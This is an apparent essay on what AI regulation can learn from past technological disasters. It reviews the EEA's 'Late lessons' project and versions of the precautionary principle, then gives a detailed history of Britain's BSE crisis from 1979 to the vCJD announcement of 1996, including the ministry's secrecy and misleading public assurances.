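# Lessons from BSE and other technological disasters for the regulation of AI

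## How lessons are drawn from past disasters

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", is a fatal brain disease of cattle. It spread through British herds in the 1980s in feed made from the remains of slaughtered animals, and some people exposed to it developed a fatal illness, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD). According to van Zwanenberg and Millstone's *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*, vets at the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) knew from the first diagnoses in 1986 that the disease might pass to humans, but judged the chance acceptably small. Doctors began to find human cases in 1995, and the political crisis broke in March 1996.

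Historians, lawyers and regulators study BSE alongside other technological disasters, such as the boiler explosions on nineteenth-century riverboats, the birth defects caused by the sedative thalidomide around 1960, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. They often add a case in which no disaster happened, when biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms) in 1974 for fear of creating new diseases. People who want rules for artificial intelligence now argue from cases like these, and the strength of their arguments depends a good deal on how they draw a new rule from an old case.

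### Three ways to learn from a disaster

An official inquiry reconstructs a single disaster. A government appoints a judge or panel to read the internal papers, question witnesses and work out who knew what and when. The British model is the Phillips Inquiry into BSE, which reported in 2000. The great strength of such an inquiry is its detail. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone could quote private ministry minutes because the Phillips Inquiry had made them public. The weakness is that a single case has no control group. If an inquiry finds a secretive office with divided loyalties, it can't show on its own whether those traits caused the disaster, because equally secretive offices elsewhere may have operated without one.

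Researchers compare many past cases by asking the same questions about each and looking for patterns that recur. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* is the best-known comparison of this kind.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the structure of some systems makes serious accidents inevitable, however careful the staff. These systems are "complex", meaning that their parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee, and "tightly coupled", meaning that trouble spreads faster than anyone can stop it. This approach is appealing for a new technology because one can apply it before the first accident. But both properties are hard to measure, and they are easy to find in any system that has just failed.

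### The "Late lessons" project

The European Environment Agency supplies information to the European Union's policymakers. Its first volume, in 2001, contained fourteen case studies, among them asbestos, benzene, collapsing fisheries, BSE and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. In the European Environment Agency's *Introduction* to that volume, the editors explain that they chose well-known hazards whose effects scientists now understood well enough for a verdict on how governments had coped. Each author answered four questions:

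- When did the first credible scientific warning of harm appear?
- What did regulators and others do, or fail to do, and when?
- What were the costs and benefits of that, and who bore them?
- What lessons might help future decisions?

The gap between the first warning and action was usually long. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported the injurious effects of asbestos dust in 1898; the British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998. Authors had the most trouble assessing costs and benefits, partly because few of them were economists and partly because no single figure can represent gains and losses that fall on different people.

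The contributors were hardly neutral, as the editors acknowledged, but their direct experience gave the chapters authority. Joe Farman, who wrote on the ozone layer, had discovered the hole in it. Peter Infante had run the first study to follow a group of benzene-exposed workers and had spent years trying to reduce such exposure.

For the second volume, the agency took advice on topics from an advisory board, its scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of occupational and environmental health. According to the European Environment Agency's *Introduction* (2013), authors now had seven questions to structure their chapters, and outside experts reviewed the chapters. The volume added old hazards, such as leaded petrol and DDT, and technologies whose dangers were still disputed, such as mobile phones and nanotechnology.

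The agency reprinted the twelve lessons of 2001 without change. In the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter that sets them out, the editors support each with evidence from the cases:

| Lesson | A case behind it |
|---|---|
| 1. Respond to ignorance as well as to risk and uncertainty | Until 1974 nobody had proposed how CFCs, the gases in aerosols and refrigerators, could destroy ozone, so no risk assessment covered it |
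| 2. Monitor for the long term and research early warnings | Nobody systematically tracked the health effects of asbestos, despite clear warnings from 1898 onwards |
| 3. Search for blind spots in the science | A satellite programme detected heavy ozone loss, and analysts set the readings aside as suspect |
| 4. Reduce obstacles between disciplines | Specialists in engines and air pollution assessed the petrol additive MTBE; they largely disregarded its effect on groundwater |
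| 5. Allow for real-world conditions | Regulators assumed that PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals, would stay inside closed equipment; they leaked, and some firms dumped them |
| 6. Examine claimed benefits as well as risks | Trials in 1953 showed that the drug DES did not prevent miscarriage in certain groups of women, yet its makers went on selling it |
| 7. Compare alternatives, and favour diverse and adaptable technologies | Near-monopolies in asbestos, PCBs and CFCs made each surprise larger |
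| 8. Use lay and local knowledge | Workers knew that asbestos and PCBs were making them ill before regulators accepted it |
| 9. Take account of different groups' values | Many people disliked the routine feeding of antibiotics to livestock well before officials restricted it |
| 10. Keep regulators independent of interested parties | In the 1930s a Californian agency's scientists lost their jobs after criticising the sardine fishery |
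| 11. Reduce institutional obstacles to learning and action | Norway accepted the evidence on acid rain in 1976, Britain in 1985 |
| 12. Avoid "paralysis by analysis" | In 1969 a British committee on farm antibiotics insisted that gaps in knowledge were no reason to wait |

The first lesson rests on a distinction between risk, uncertainty and ignorance that also matters for the later lessons. Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each. Under *uncertainty*, they know the outcomes but have no sound basis for the probabilities. Under *ignorance*, some of the outcomes have not occurred to anyone. The editors sensibly suggest preparing for ignorance by considering how hard a surprise would be to undo. Nobody in 1930 could have predicted the ozone hole, but chemists could have worked out that a substance which persists for decades and spreads everywhere would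 take decades to go away if it proved harmful.

The list as a whole is less helpful when a regulator has to make a decision. Most of the lessons advise finding out more and consulting more widely, while the twelfth advises against waiting. A regulator has to choose when to stop asking and act, and the editors concede that more study sometimes delays that point. Research into crashing bird populations around the Great Lakes, for example, kept finding new possible causes. The lessons are, as the editors say, general enough to apply to virtually any problem of risk management, but for that reason they rarely settle a particular one.

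### Three wordings of the precautionary principle

Both volumes defend the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious danger before anyone has proved it. German scientists and officials developed it in the 1970s, when they suspected that air pollution was killing forests. It has since been worded in several ways, and people who argue about it often have different versions in mind.

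The most widely cited version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a state may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". This rule is weak because it removes one excuse for delay but still allows a government to decline a measure that costs too much.

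Thirty-two scientists, lawyers, officials and activists agreed on a stronger rule at a meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in the United States. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published the text as *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). It says that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". Unlike the earlier rule, it does not require the precautions to be cost-effective or the threatened damage to be serious or irreversible. It also shifts the burden of proof to whoever proposes the activity, who has to make the case that it is safe.

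The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) takes a position between the two. It starts from the conflict between the freedom of people and firms and the need to reduce risk. The Commission says precautionary measures should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory and consistent with earlier measures. Officials should weigh the advantages and disadvantages of acting and of not acting, and review each measure as new data arrive. They may require a producer to supply the missing evidence, but only case by case. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary, European consumers must normally show that a product is dangerous, with exceptions for medicines, pesticides and food additives.

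BSE in early 1988 shows how much these rules differ. There was no evidence that people could catch the disease, but no one could rule it out. No reliable test could detect the infection in a live animal before symptoms appeared. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone estimate that eradicating the disease would have cost £12–15 billion. The government would have had to slaughter almost the entire national herd, since almost every dairy herd had eaten suspect feed and most beef cattle came from dairy stock. At the other extreme, it could have bought up only the visibly sick cattle, most of which farmers were then selling for food, for about £1.5 million. An intermediate option was to ban the tissues most likely to carry infection.

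The versions of the precautionary principle would have led to different decisions on BSE had they bound the ministry at the time, assuming that Principle 15 covered food as well as the environment. Under the Rio wording, officials could not have refused the £1.5 million scheme on the ground that human infection was unproven, but they could have refused the slaughter, which cost about ten thousand times as much, as poor value. Under the Wingspread wording, the beef industry would have had to show that meat from exposed herds was safe. It had no means of doing so, and on a strict reading sales from nearly every herd would have stopped. A looser reading is possible, because the signatories also wanted decision-makers to examine all the alternatives, including no action. The Commission's conditions suggest a middle course, in which the ministry would have taken the sick animals and the suspect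 tissues out of food at once, paid for the missing experiments, and then tightened or relaxed the ban according to the results. A minister's promise to "follow the precautionary principle" therefore means very little unless the minister specifies which version.

### Two errors, and the trouble with judging them later

A regulator can act on a false alarm and restrict something harmless (a false positive, or Type I error), or ignore a true alarm (a false negative, or Type II error). Regulators need better evidence to reduce both errors, because with the same evidence, a lower standard of proof means fewer missed dangers but more false alarms, and a higher standard does the reverse.

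Scientists guard more against false alarms than against missed effects. By convention, they accept a finding only if chance alone would produce it less than one time in 20, or one in 100, so a small study can easily miss a real effect. This is a reasonable way to build knowledge, but the European Environment Agency's editors object to it as a rule for public safety, and they show that law already uses other standards. A Swedish chemicals law of 1973 let a regulator act on only a scientific suspicion of risk, while a manufacturer had to prove safety beyond reasonable doubt.

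The right standard depends on how much harm each error would do. Suppose a precaution costs C and would entirely prevent a harm H that has probability p. On average, acting is cheaper when p × H is greater than C, or p is greater than C/H. If the precaution costs a thousandth of the harm, a chance of one in a thousand is enough. The agency's favourite illustration is John Snow, the London doctor who in 1854 persuaded the authorities to remove the handle from a water pump that he suspected of spreading cholera. Most medical opinion was against him, and Robert Koch did not announce the microbe responsible for another thirty years. If Snow had been wrong, some Londoners would have had to walk further for water. The outbreak was already declining, so removing the handle probably saved fewer lives than is commonly believed. The formula is much less useful under uncertainty or ignorance, when nobody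 can estimate p.

All fourteen cases in the 2001 volume were true alarms that people ignored. The editors also invited industry representatives to submit false alarms, but found none of the suggestions robust enough to print. For the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* and accepted four. To qualify, a case needed government action against a suspected risk, followed by at least "high confidence" in evidence that the risk was absent. About a third of the 88 failed this demanding test because scientists had not settled the question. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, had already objected that an earlier version of the count used questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as real. The objection has force because the four are only the proven false alarms, and a ban can prevent that proof, since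 nobody gathers much data on a product that has left the market.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable than it was, distorts the record further. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, giving different groups different endings, and asked everyone how likely each ending had been. People who had been told an ending rated it as more likely than people who had been told none, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know it. "Late lessons" sought conclusions that reflected "the spirit of the times" and not the luxury of hindsight, but instructing people to set hindsight aside probably does little. It helps more to reconstruct what information an official had on a given day, including the warnings that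 came to nothing.

### Acting early, and testing an analogy

Even a regulator with perfect judgement would face a problem of timing. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change it cheaply but does not know what needs changing. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of the motor car. An Edwardian royal commission thought the car's worst problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

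This is the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge drew a practical conclusion from it, though people often quote it as a reason for despair. Since forecasts will fail, he wanted decision-makers to prefer reversible options, watch for signs of error, and keep the consequences of a mistake small. The seventh of the "Late lessons" is close to this, and the editors argue for it on the similar grounds that technologies tend to "lock in" early, sometimes through chance or a head start more than merit. On this view, early warnings are valuable because they arrive while change is still easy, even though they are also weakest then.

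Applying a lesson from one technology to another is reasoning by analogy, and analogies are easy to misuse. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, whose Harvard courses taught officials how to use history, proposed two steps to take before asking what to do. The first is to sort the facts of the present case into what is known, what is unclear and what is merely presumed. The second is to list the similarities and differences between past and present.

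One of their cases was the American swine flu scare of 1976, which is also among Hansen and Tickner's four false alarms. Officials had the 1918 pandemic in mind, and the likenesses were alarming, since a virus that seemed related to the 1918 strain had killed a young soldier. But the virus had not spread beyond one army base, and doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that had killed many victims in 1918. Listing these likenesses and differences would not have settled whether President Ford should order vaccine, but it might well have shown him that making the vaccine and injecting it into the whole population were separate decisions.

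A comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. Critics object to this comparison because AI, unlike a bomb, is a general-purpose technology. Hatz found that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI can itself be a useful lesson.

Most of the present argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models write text and software, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China, and release new ones every few months.

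## The BSE crisis in Britain, from the first cases to 1996

### Rendering, and the rules withdrawn in 1979

Slaughterhouses produce a lot of material that people will not eat. Since at least the beginning of the twentieth century, firms called renderers have cooked it, drawn off the fat and sold the dry remainder as meat and bone meal, a protein supplement for farm animals. The meal suited British dairy farmers because their cows gave a lot of milk on a high-protein diet, and it raised yields more than soya did.

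Rendering carcasses into animal feed had a known danger. If an infection survived the cooking, one diseased carcass could infect many animals, and the feed would become more infectious when those animals were rendered in turn. In 1979 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an expert body that advised the government, recommended minimum processing standards for renderers. The Labour government lost the general election before it could follow the advice. According to van Zwanenberg and Millstone, Margaret Thatcher's incoming government withdrew the proposed regulations as unnecessary and too restrictive, and said the industry should decide how to run its equipment.

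Nobody knows whether the standards would have prevented BSE. The Phillips Inquiry concluded that the disease probably came from a novel source in the early 1970s, so a few cattle may already have had it by 1979. In *The Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) Epidemic in the United Kingdom*, a case study for the International Risk Governance Council, Cleeland suggests that the failure to act at this point may have been crucial. That is possible, but the Royal Commission was concerned with pathogens in general, and the agents that cause diseases like BSE survive heat that destroys ordinary bacteria and viruses. Standards written for ordinary pathogens might only have slowed BSE.

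In the mid-1970s the United States had taken a more specific precaution against scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep that was common in British flocks. The US Department of Agriculture decided to keep sheep and goats with scrapie, or exposed to it, out of both human food and animal feed. It wanted to protect other flocks, and it also worried about a possible link with Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare and fatal brain disease in people. Britain did nothing similar. Such a rule would have been fairly cheap, and it might have prevented the whole epidemic if BSE began as scrapie. The inquiry came to believe that BSE began in some other way, in which case the rule would probably have made little difference.

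### A new disease and an embargo

The earliest suspected case was on a Sussex farm in December 1984. A post-mortem on a cow from the same farm in September 1985 showed the disease, although nobody confirmed it as BSE until June 1987. By November 1986 the ministry's Central Veterinary Laboratory had identified a new disease of cattle that closely resembled scrapie.

Both are transmissible spongiform encephalopathies, incurable diseases that leave the brain full of tiny holes. Most scientists attribute them to prions, misfolded proteins that make normal proteins in the brain misfold too. Cleeland puts the incubation period of BSE at between 30 months and eight years, so an infected cow could look healthy for years and go to slaughter undetected. The long incubation period also meant that the results of decisions about BSE took years to become visible.

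At this stage the ministry neither told other people about the disease nor made it notifiable, which would have obliged farmers and vets to report suspected cases. Both steps would have cost very little. In December 1986 the ministry imposed strict confidentiality on the laboratory's scientists, and during the first half of 1987 it restricted information even within the State Veterinary Service, its own network of vets.

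The internal papers make the reasons fairly clear. When the Chief Veterinary Officer first told his minister about BSE, he warned of the possible effect on exports and feared that publicity would bring "hysterical demands for immediate, draconian Government measures". An official argued against making BSE notifiable partly because the public might infer that the ministry knew of some danger in meat or milk. This was an odd reason to forgo compulsory reporting, since the ministry could not count cases properly without it.

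The embargo eased in mid-1987, but most outside scientists, doctors and senior officials in other departments did not learn of BSE until early 1988. By 15 December 1987, about thirteen months after the laboratory identified the disease, the ministry's investigators had concluded that meat and bone meal was the probable cause, and further work soon confirmed it. A ban on the feed came into force seven months after the December finding.

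### The scrapie theory

In 1987 the ministry also adopted the theory that BSE was scrapie, a sheep disease, which had spread to cattle through feed rendered from infected sheep. The theory was reassuring because it implied that beef was probably as safe as lamb. Scrapie had been in sheep for at least 200 years, and there was no evidence that anyone had caught CJD from eating them.

The Phillips Inquiry later described the theory as "reasonable but fallacious". It was reasonable because the two diseases looked alike and cattle feed did contain the remains of sheep. It was also partly right, since the feed was spreading the disease, and banning it made sense whichever animal the infection had come from.

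To conclude that beef was safe, though, officials also had to assume that BSE came from sheep and that the scrapie agent would behave in cattle as it had in sheep. There was already evidence against relying on the second assumption. In 1987, the scrapie researcher Richard Kimberlin and his colleagues published work indicating that once a strain of scrapie has jumped to a new species, nobody can predict which species it will infect next. So even if cattle had caught the disease from sheep, two centuries of people eating lamb without harm would have been weak evidence that beef was safe.

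The inquiry later rejected the sheep origin altogether. The Independent's *Inquiry rejects outright belief that disease is 'sheep scrapie in cattle'* quotes Lord Phillips at the launch of his report in 2000 as calling BSE "a new, and more potent disease than scrapie". Van Zwanenberg and Millstone, writing at about the same time, thought that the origin was still unclear and that BSE could have come from scrapie, from a disease that arose spontaneously in cattle, or from something else.

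An obvious way to test the theory that BSE came from scrapie was to feed cattle scrapie-infected rations and see whether they developed BSE. Nobody started that experiment until 1996. BSE takes so long to incubate that even an experiment begun in 1987 would have come too late for the decisions of 1988, but it could have produced evidence by the early 1990s, when ministers were still relying on the theory in public.

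### The options in early 1988

By early 1988 the ministry knew that the disease was spreading fast and that feed was the likely cause, but nobody knew whether people were at risk. A senior official in its Animal Health Group told colleagues that they had to face the possibility of BSE crossing to another species. The table lists the main options from cheapest to most expensive, with van Zwanenberg and Millstone's costs where they give them.

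| Option | Estimated cost | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Share information with doctors and outside scientists | Almost nothing | Partly, from early 1988 |
| Take visibly sick cattle out of food and compensate farmers | About £1.5 million | Adopted in August 1988 |
| Ban suspect tissues from all cattle in food | No estimate | Adopted for some tissues in November 1989 |
| Ban food from every animal in an affected herd | No estimate | Not adopted before the crisis of 1996 |
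| Slaughter every animal that might have eaten infected feed | £12–15 billion | Never adopted |

Both figures are rough. The lower one is based on a cost of at most £1,000 for each sick animal. About 1,200 cases were recorded in 1987 and the first half of 1988, and some certainly went unrecorded because reporting was still voluntary. The higher figure is based on a national herd of about 12 million cattle and the £865 a head that farmers received in 1996. That comes to about £10.4 billion, and the costs of slaughter, incineration and lost jobs raise it to £15 billion.

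Even perfect science could not have determined which option in this table to choose, because someone still had to decide how much to spend on reducing a risk of unknown size, and who should pay. But the cheap options needed little deliberation. The government could have kept visibly sick cattle out of food for less than the price of a modest public building.

In February 1988, as journalists began to take an interest, senior officials recommended slaughtering sick cattle and compensating their owners. Privately, they argued mainly that if BSE turned out to infect people, the public would blame the government for having left sick animals in the food supply. The agriculture minister, John MacGregor, refused. His private secretary recorded that MacGregor could not see where the offsetting savings would come from and thought slaughter would make the export position worse. MacGregor was also concerned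 about sugar beet growers, who were asking for compensation on the ground that it would help stop a disease spreading. The ministry had been publicly turning them down.

MacGregor's refusal brought in the government's doctors, more or less by accident. Officials advised ministers that a decision to leave sick cattle in human food needed the support of Sir Donald Acheson, the Chief Medical Officer and the government's most senior doctor. So Acheson first heard about the disease in March 1988, nearly a year and a half after the laboratory identified it. He insisted on a committee of outside experts.

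### The Southwood working party and the feed ban

Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, chaired the small committee of outside experts. At its first meeting, on 20 June 1988, it insisted that visibly sick cattle be kept out of human food and animal feed, and that farmers be compensated. Its advice secured measures that the ministry's own officials had failed to get in four months. BSE became notifiable on 21 June, and the slaughter scheme began on 8 August.

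Also on 20 June, the ministry announced that it would ban feeding protein from ruminants (cattle, sheep and other animals that chew the cud) to other ruminants. This measure addressed the cause of the epidemic, but it had two weaknesses.

One problem with the legal order was the delay before it took effect on 18 July. Cleeland dates the order to 14 June and explains that the ministry deliberately gave feed companies five weeks to clear their stocks. Many thousands more animals became infected during that time. She thinks the ministry allowed this partly because it did not know how high the infection rate was, which earlier compulsory reporting would have helped to show.

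The other weakness, which lasted much longer, was that firms could still put the same protein into feed for pigs and poultry. Officials had considered banning it from feed for all farm animals but rejected the idea because it would have destroyed the renderers' main market, which was pig and poultry feed. They knew they were taking a risk. Keith Meldrum, by then the Chief Veterinary Officer, privately admitted that pig feed might contain the agent and that nobody knew whether pigs could catch the disease.

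The gamble failed because feed meant for pigs and poultry contaminated cattle feed for about six years. In March 1991 vets confirmed the first case of BSE in an animal born after the ban. A complete ban would have been costly for the renderers but much easier to enforce, since there would have been no legal supply of the dangerous material to leak into cattle feed.

The partial ban also left British firms free to sell the meal abroad. Exports of meat and bone meal to the rest of the European Community roughly doubled, from 12,553 tonnes in 1988 to 25,005 tonnes in 1989, and cattle ate some of it. In the summer of 1989 the European Commission asked Britain to stop the trade, and Britain refused. Some countries then banned imports, while others waited years. The Community did not ban feeding mammalian protein to ruminants in all member states until June 1994. BSE eventually reached at least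 28 other countries, though about half of them found only a handful of cases.

The number of sick cattle in Britain kept rising long after the feed ban of July 1988, and vets recorded the 100,000th case in July 1993. Cattle that ate infected feed in early 1988 typically fell ill in 1992 or 1993, so even a perfectly enforced ban would have seemed useless for several years. Officials therefore could not easily tell whether cattle were still eating infected feed or falling ill from infections that predated the ban. Their best evidence came from animals born after the ban began.

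### The offal ban of November 1989

Southwood's committee had dealt with visibly ill cattle but had not recommended any control on food from infected animals that still looked healthy, although their tissues would also carry the agent. Because there was no test for live animals, any such control would have had to cover the entire national herd. Southwood explained in 1996 that the committee had thought a ban on all cattle brains was "a no-goer", because the ministry already considered the committee's proposals quite revolutionary. The committee had therefore limited its advice to what it thought the ministry would accept, and the ministry presented it to the public as science.

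The committee reported in February 1989. Nine months later, on 13 November, the ministry banned "specified bovine offal", meaning the brain and certain other organs, from human food. Pet food had a good deal to do with the change of mind. One of the government's expert advisers told officials in confidence that he had also worked as a consultant for the pet food industry and had recommended keeping bovine offal out of its products. Pet food makers and meat processors then told the ministry that they intended to remove the offal voluntarily. Ministers did not want industry to upstage them or, presumably, to have to explain why pets were better protected than children.

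The ministry chose tissues that were easy to remove and had little commercial value, as well as considering infectivity. No experiments had yet shown which organs of cattle carried the agent, so scientists had to reason from related diseases in other animals. They inferred that lymph nodes and peripheral nerves (those outside the brain and spinal cord) were almost certainly highly infectious, but slaughterhouse workers could not practicably cut them out. The liver probably carried lower levels, but it was worth money.

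It also exempted calves under six months old. Abattoirs did not normally split the carcasses of calves, so removing the spinal cord would have raised their costs. The exemption was safe only if cows could not pass BSE to their calves, and scientists already knew that ewes could pass scrapie to their lambs. The ministry had begun to fund research on the question only in 1989.

Despite its gaps, the ban gave substantial protection, because the brain and spinal cord are among the most infectious parts of an animal with BSE. Its lateness probably did more harm than its gaps. The microbiologist Stephen Dealler estimated that between mid-1988 and the end of 1989 people ate about 30,000 infected cattle that were at least halfway through the incubation period. The rule against selling sick animals was in force for most of that period, so nearly all of these cattle looked well. Spending £1.5 million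 to buy up some 1,200 sick animals earlier would have been right, and very cheap, but it would have removed only a small fraction of the infected cattle that people were eating, even if the sick ones were individually the most dangerous.

### The cats of 1990 and the assurances to Parliament

On 10 May 1990 vets confirmed that a Siamese cat called Max had died of a spongiform encephalopathy. More cases in cats followed. This was the most important new evidence since the feed investigation, because cats do not catch scrapie. BSE could infect animals that scrapie could not, apparently through food, so officials could no longer infer from two centuries of people eating sheep that BSE was unlikely to infect people. In September, a laboratory experiment infected a pig with BSE. The next day the government extended the offal ban to all animal feed.

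The cases in cats did not prove that people could catch BSE, and ministers could reasonably say that the risk still appeared small. The Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), a permanent expert body that the government had set up in April, took roughly that position. In May it told policy-makers that what was known did not justify saying categorically that there was no risk to humans, but also that it was inappropriate to insist on zero risk.

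Ministers were much more categorical. That month John Gummer, who had succeeded MacGregor as agriculture minister, appeared on television encouraging his young daughter to eat a beefburger. On 7 June he told MPs that clear scientific evidence showed British beef to be "perfectly safe". There was no such evidence, as his own advisers had said a few weeks before.

Officials also edited the experts' wording. In 1990 SEAC drafted a paper on the safety of beef for the Chief Medical Officer. The draft acknowledged that some offal outside the ban had on rare occasions shown low levels of infectivity in related diseases, and that no scientist could absolutely guarantee the safety of British beef. It was then circulated in the two departments for suggested changes. The agriculture official who sent the result to ministers told them that editing had removed "the most potentially inflammatory pieces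 of drafting".

When ministers did admit that they could not be sure about scrapie, they claimed instead that the offal ban kept all potentially contaminated material out of food. This was a second false assurance, because the ministry's own scientists had made sure that senior policy-makers knew the controls would only reduce exposure. For several years, experts advised that there was a "very small risk" while ministers claimed there was "no risk". The difference had practical consequences in the slaughterhouses, though it may have seemed a harmless simplification for a nervous public.

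### How the assurances blocked cheap precautions

A minister who has said that a risk is small can say that a new precaution will make it smaller. But if he has said that there is no risk, a new precaution suggests that he was wrong and leads people to ask about the next one. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue that this stopped the ministry from adopting several measures that would have cost very little, and they have two good examples from its files.

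The first concerns mechanically recovered meat, the scraps that machines strip from a carcass after butchers have taken the main cuts. Processors used it in cheap meat products, and experts widely accepted that it could contain pieces of highly infectious nervous tissue. Several people raised the danger at a ministry meeting in September 1989, while officials were preparing the offal ban. According to the minutes, those present acknowledged that it was illogical to ban some nervous tissue and leave this in, and noted how easily the ministry might have to concede that other material was dangerous too. The minutes record that "it was agreed not to raise it."

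In February 1990 the Institute of Environmental Health Officers, whose members enforced the rules in slaughterhouses, told the ministry that every existing way of removing a cow's brain contaminated the meat on the head. It recommended cutting off the head meat before opening the skull, which would cost almost nothing. Agriculture ministers had qualms about the existing practice and thought the government should ban it, but their civil servants talked them out of it. A senior official in the Meat Hygiene Division wrote that new rules would fuel debate about BSE and lead to demands for action on spinal cords, and that banning the splitting of spinal columns would seriously damage the industry and its exports. He expected people to worry next about nerves and lymph nodes, which nobody could remove.

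Both episodes came before Gummer's statement to Parliament, so it did not cause them. The ministry had been giving reassurances since it adopted the scrapie theory, and officials were protecting that general position. Their position is also hard to separate from commercial interest. The official who objected to the change in brain removal worried about the public debate because he expected it to lead to expensive rules. Still, that change, at least, was not expensive in itself, and neither its cost nor doubts about whether it would work led officials to reject it.

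Van Zwanenberg and Millstone believe that the ministry would have found precautions easier to adopt if it had said honestly that some risk remained, that removing all of it was impractical, and that it would take the cheap steps first. This is plausible, though nobody can test it. Candour in 1990 might also have made beef sales collapse, as they did in 1996, when far fewer infected animals were reaching the shops. The files do show that officials expected each small admission to do them more damage than the last.

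The same concern affected research and surveillance. The Public Health Laboratory Service, which normally tracked new diseases in people, stayed outside BSE policy throughout. According to the Chief Medical Officer for Wales, the objection was that involving it would amount to admitting a possible risk to human health. A random post-mortem survey of cattle in abattoirs would have shown how many infected animals people were eating, and laboratories were available to do it at fairly low cost. Britain's only such survey before 2001 took place in 1999 and covered only cattle barred from human food.

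### Abattoirs in breach, and the announcement of 20 March 1996

The official position changed very little from 1990 to 1995, and politicians were only partly responsible for this. In March 1992, after nearly two years of cases in cats, the government's scientific advisers on SEAC concluded that the existing measures adequately protected human and animal health. Their conclusion depended on slaughterhouses carrying out those measures.

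In 1995 enforcement officers made unannounced visits to abattoirs and found that about 48% were not complying with the offal rules. This figure counts abattoirs, not the amount of infected tissue that reached the food supply, and some breaches may have been minor. But the offal ban was the main protection for people who ate beef, and ministers had described it as complete for more than five years.

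The ministry had given abattoirs little reason to take the ban seriously. It had insisted in 1990 that the ban was not necessary on scientific grounds, so it could hardly tell slaughtermen that lives depended on it. A representative of the enforcement officers later said they had the impression that the rules were perhaps "a bit of window dressing". Cleeland also blames the ban's drafting, which made it almost unenforceable. The government tightened the rules in August 1995 and began to enforce them rigorously.

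Late in 1994 a few young patients began to show symptoms like those of CJD, which normally affects older people. Stephen Churchill, the first known victim, died on 21 May 1995 at the age of 19. In September the government still considered the evidence of a link with BSE insufficient. With so few cases, this was a defensible reading of the statistics, but it was a much less defensible reason for confidence, because any human disease with an incubation period of several years would begin with a few cases.

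The national CJD surveillance unit, which looked for changes in the pattern of the human disease, kept collecting cases and found that they formed a consistent and previously unrecognised type. SEAC reviewed the evidence in March 1996 and concluded that eating food contaminated with BSE was the most probable cause. The evidence was still circumstantial. The new disease had appeared in the country with the great majority of BSE cases, some years after people there were exposed to BSE. Laboratory studies in 1996 and 1997 provided more direct evidence by showing that the new disease and BSE shared features not found in scrapie or ordinary CJD.

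On 20 March 1996 Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary, announced the link between BSE and a new variant of CJD in humans. A week later the European Union banned British beef exports to the whole world, and the government lost the trade it had been trying to protect since 1986. On 29 March it brought in emergency restrictions on beef for human consumption.

### The toll

Cattle were the most numerous victims. Cleeland puts the number of cases in Britain at between 170,000 and nearly 200,000, counting only animals that showed signs of the disease and were reported. The government had another 4.4 million cattle killed as a precaution.

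The latest official count, from the National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit (2025), is 178 British deaths from vCJD as of 10 February 2025, with no living patients. The unit had confirmed 123 of these cases by examining brain tissue and classed the other 55 as probable. The most recent death was in 2016.

There have been far fewer cases of vCJD than scientists feared. In 1999 the neurologist John Collinge thought there might be no more than another hundred cases, or eventually up to a million. Nobody could narrow the range much, because nobody knew the human incubation period or how much infected tissue it took to cause the disease. The total may still rise slightly. Almost all victims had the same version of the prion protein gene, and in related diseases people with other versions can carry the infection for decades before falling ill. Doctors identified the first vCJD patient with a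 different version in 2016, and some researchers have warned of a second wave, though none has appeared so far.

Most of the government's spending on BSE came after the announcement. In 1998 the agricultural departments forecast that they would spend £4.2 billion on BSE between 1996 and 2001, mainly to compensate farmers for older cattle that could no longer go into food and to support slaughterhouses and renderers. This was about 2,800 times the cost of the slaughter scheme for sick animals that MacGregor had turned down. But people had been eating infected cattle since before anyone identified BSE, so introducing that scheme in February 1988 could not have undone their exposure and probably would not have prevented the crisis. Slaughtering the national herd would have cost about three times the forecast spending even on the lowest estimate, so the spending does not show that ministers should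 have done that either. It is better compared with the cost of precautions such as an earlier offal ban, a feed ban without exceptions and a different order of work in removing brains, which together would have cut exposure considerably for a small part of the money.

Private firms lost heavily as well. Beef exports, which had been worth £700 million a year, stopped completely. In the twelve months after March 1996, the market for British beef shrank by an estimated 36% in real terms, at a cost to the economy of about £1.15 billion. The European ban lasted until May 2006, and a few countries further away kept theirs until 2019.

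## What the BSE inquiry and its critics concluded

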